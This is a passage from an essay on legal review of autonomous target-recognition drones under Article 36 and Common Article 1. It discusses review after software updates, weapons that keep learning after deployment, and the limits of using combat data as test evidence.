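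Australia reviews autonomous weapons throughout their service, which is closer to continuous review. Goussac and Liivoja argue that Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect for" humanitarian law, offers a legal basis for this approach. Unlike Article 36, this duty is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review before fielding, but considers it narrower than Article 36 in that it covers only humanitarian law and does not require reviews during study and development.

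Requiring a full legal review after each material change is better than requiring one after every update. If a developer updated a drone weekly, reviewing every update would mean a small legal office had to complete 52 reviews a year for one weapon, and it would soon start signing them without reading them. The weakness of Buchan's material-change test is that nobody can tell from the size of an update whether its effects are material. Retraining the target-recognition software could have minor effects or could change which people the drone kills.

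The two views are compatible if engineers test every update and lawyers review the ones that matter. For the example drone, the procedure could be:

1. The testers run the old and new versions on the same sealed images and the same simulated attacks.
2. They compare the results scene by scene as well as in total.
3. They send the update to the reviewer if the error rate passes an agreed limit, if the drone starts to choose any type of protected vehicle it used to spare, or if the military wants to use it against new targets or in a new setting.

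Comparing the versions scene by scene matters because a lower error total can include new errors. Suppose the old version wrongly selected six civilian vehicles from the sealed set and the new one wrongly selects five. If four of those five are ambulances that the old version did not select, the change is material even though the total fell.

The model practices would add a test before every move to a different operational environment, even if the software stayed the same. Buchan also requires a new review when the law changes. If the Geneva talks produce a binding protocol, a state that joined it would have to review the drone again, even with unchanged software.

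Urgent updates leave little time for a ministry's procedures. Germany combines its legal reviews of cyber tools with the planning of particular operations, and Vestner and Borgesano suggest this as a model. This approach would suit a drone that needs new software within hours, as long as the test set and the limits are ready in advance. Buchan doubts that, without a prepared test set and limits, commanders and their lawyers in the field would have the technical knowledge to review such a system.

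### Weapons that keep learning after deployment

The example drone's software stays fixed between updates. A drone that kept learning on the battlefield would be much harder to review, because its behaviour could change without an engineer deciding to change it.

A review before deployment would have to anticipate every situation that might teach the drone something, what it would learn and whether the result would be lawful. This is probably impossible except for systems with very little freedom to learn. Lawyers have therefore suggested periodic reviews in the field. That solution is lawful only within limits, which follow from the purpose of Article 36:

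1. A state must determine whether a weapon's use would be lawful before it uses the weapon in that way.
2. A drone that learns may behave differently next month from how it behaves today.
3. If reviewers examine only its present behaviour, it may act in ways that nobody has reviewed before they return.
4. Each review must therefore cover what the drone does now and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review.

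The fourth step means that engineers have to either restrict what the drone can learn between reviews or schedule reviews more often. The greater the legal risk from what it might learn, the tighter the restrictions or the more frequent the reviews must be. Weekly reviews, for example, are not frequent enough if reviewers can't predict with enough confidence what the drone will learn in a week.

Some learning would not need a fresh review. For example, a drone might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving tank, which is a better way to hit the same target. That is acceptable if the software cannot also increase the risk of unlawful attacks. The state would have to review the drone again if it learned to strike closer to civilians because more of its attacks then succeeded. Learning to recognise civilians more reliably is welcome in principle, but the same change might also relax a limit that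 protects them, so engineers would still have to test it.

Practical problems remain even when the learning has limits. If 500 drones learn separately, they may become 500 slightly different weapons, and testing one would reveal little about the rest. Reviewers would need access to the drones near the front, and the right equipment and expertise. Engineers could program each drone to report when its behaviour had changed enough to need a review, but would then have to show that the reports were reliable. The model practices add that learning during operations can carry a system into untested states and make it more vulnerable to cyberattack.

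The drones can get most of the benefit of learning in flight without these problems by sending recordings back to a base, where engineers retrain one model, test it and distribute it as an ordinary update. This is slower, but leaves the reviewer with a single fixed version to assess.

### Combat data as test evidence

Wartime recordings contain much of what simulators leave out. Ukrainian drone crews have filmed real tanks in mud, under nets and behind smoke, along with the civilian traffic around them. Weapons development in Ukraine is also unusually decentralised. In April 2026 the ICRC held a meeting in Kyiv on how legal reviews can work when many groups develop, acquire and modify weapons, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from the Harvard research programme HLS PILAC.

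Article 36 does not prevent a reviewer from using recordings of past operations as evidence. But a state reverses the order Article 36 requires if it fields an unreviewed weapon to collect the evidence it lacks, for example by sending a drone into combat to find out whether it can distinguish tanks from buses. The duties of distinction and precaution also apply to every attack, and wanting more data does not excuse violating them.

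A state can get realistic data lawfully by running the drone's software without giving it control of a weapon. The software processes video from a reconnaissance flight or from a drone under human control, and records which vehicles it would have attacked. Analysts then compare its choices with what they know about the vehicles. The software's mistakes put nobody at risk, and a few months of flights could produce thousands of varied encounters. This method tests only recognition, so it does not show how the drone would fly or how an enemy would behave once it knew that the software was choosing targets.

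Data from actual attacks is more complete but harder to trust, because the attacker often cannot find out who was in the vehicle. Suppose a force makes 10,000 attacks, 40 of them on the wrong target, and later discovers a quarter of those mistakes. Its records will show ten mistakes, or one in 1,000, when the true rate is one in 250. If engineers train the next version on those records, they will teach it that the other 30 vehicles were correct targets. Crews also choose where to send their drones, so the recordings will over-represent places where they expected to succeed. And evidence from one front may be of little use on another with different vehicles, weather or enemy tactics.

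Combat results are most useful for checking an approval that a state has already given on other grounds. The model practices suggest that governments set standards for investigating serious incidents, including when outsiders should take part and how much to publish. In 2016 the campaign group Article 36 found no evidence that states were following the ICRC's advice to reopen a review when new evidence emerges after deployment. A reviewer who approves the example drone could make that advice harder to neglect by having the approval lapse after a set limit, such as six months or the first 200 attacks, unless somebody has investigated the results.
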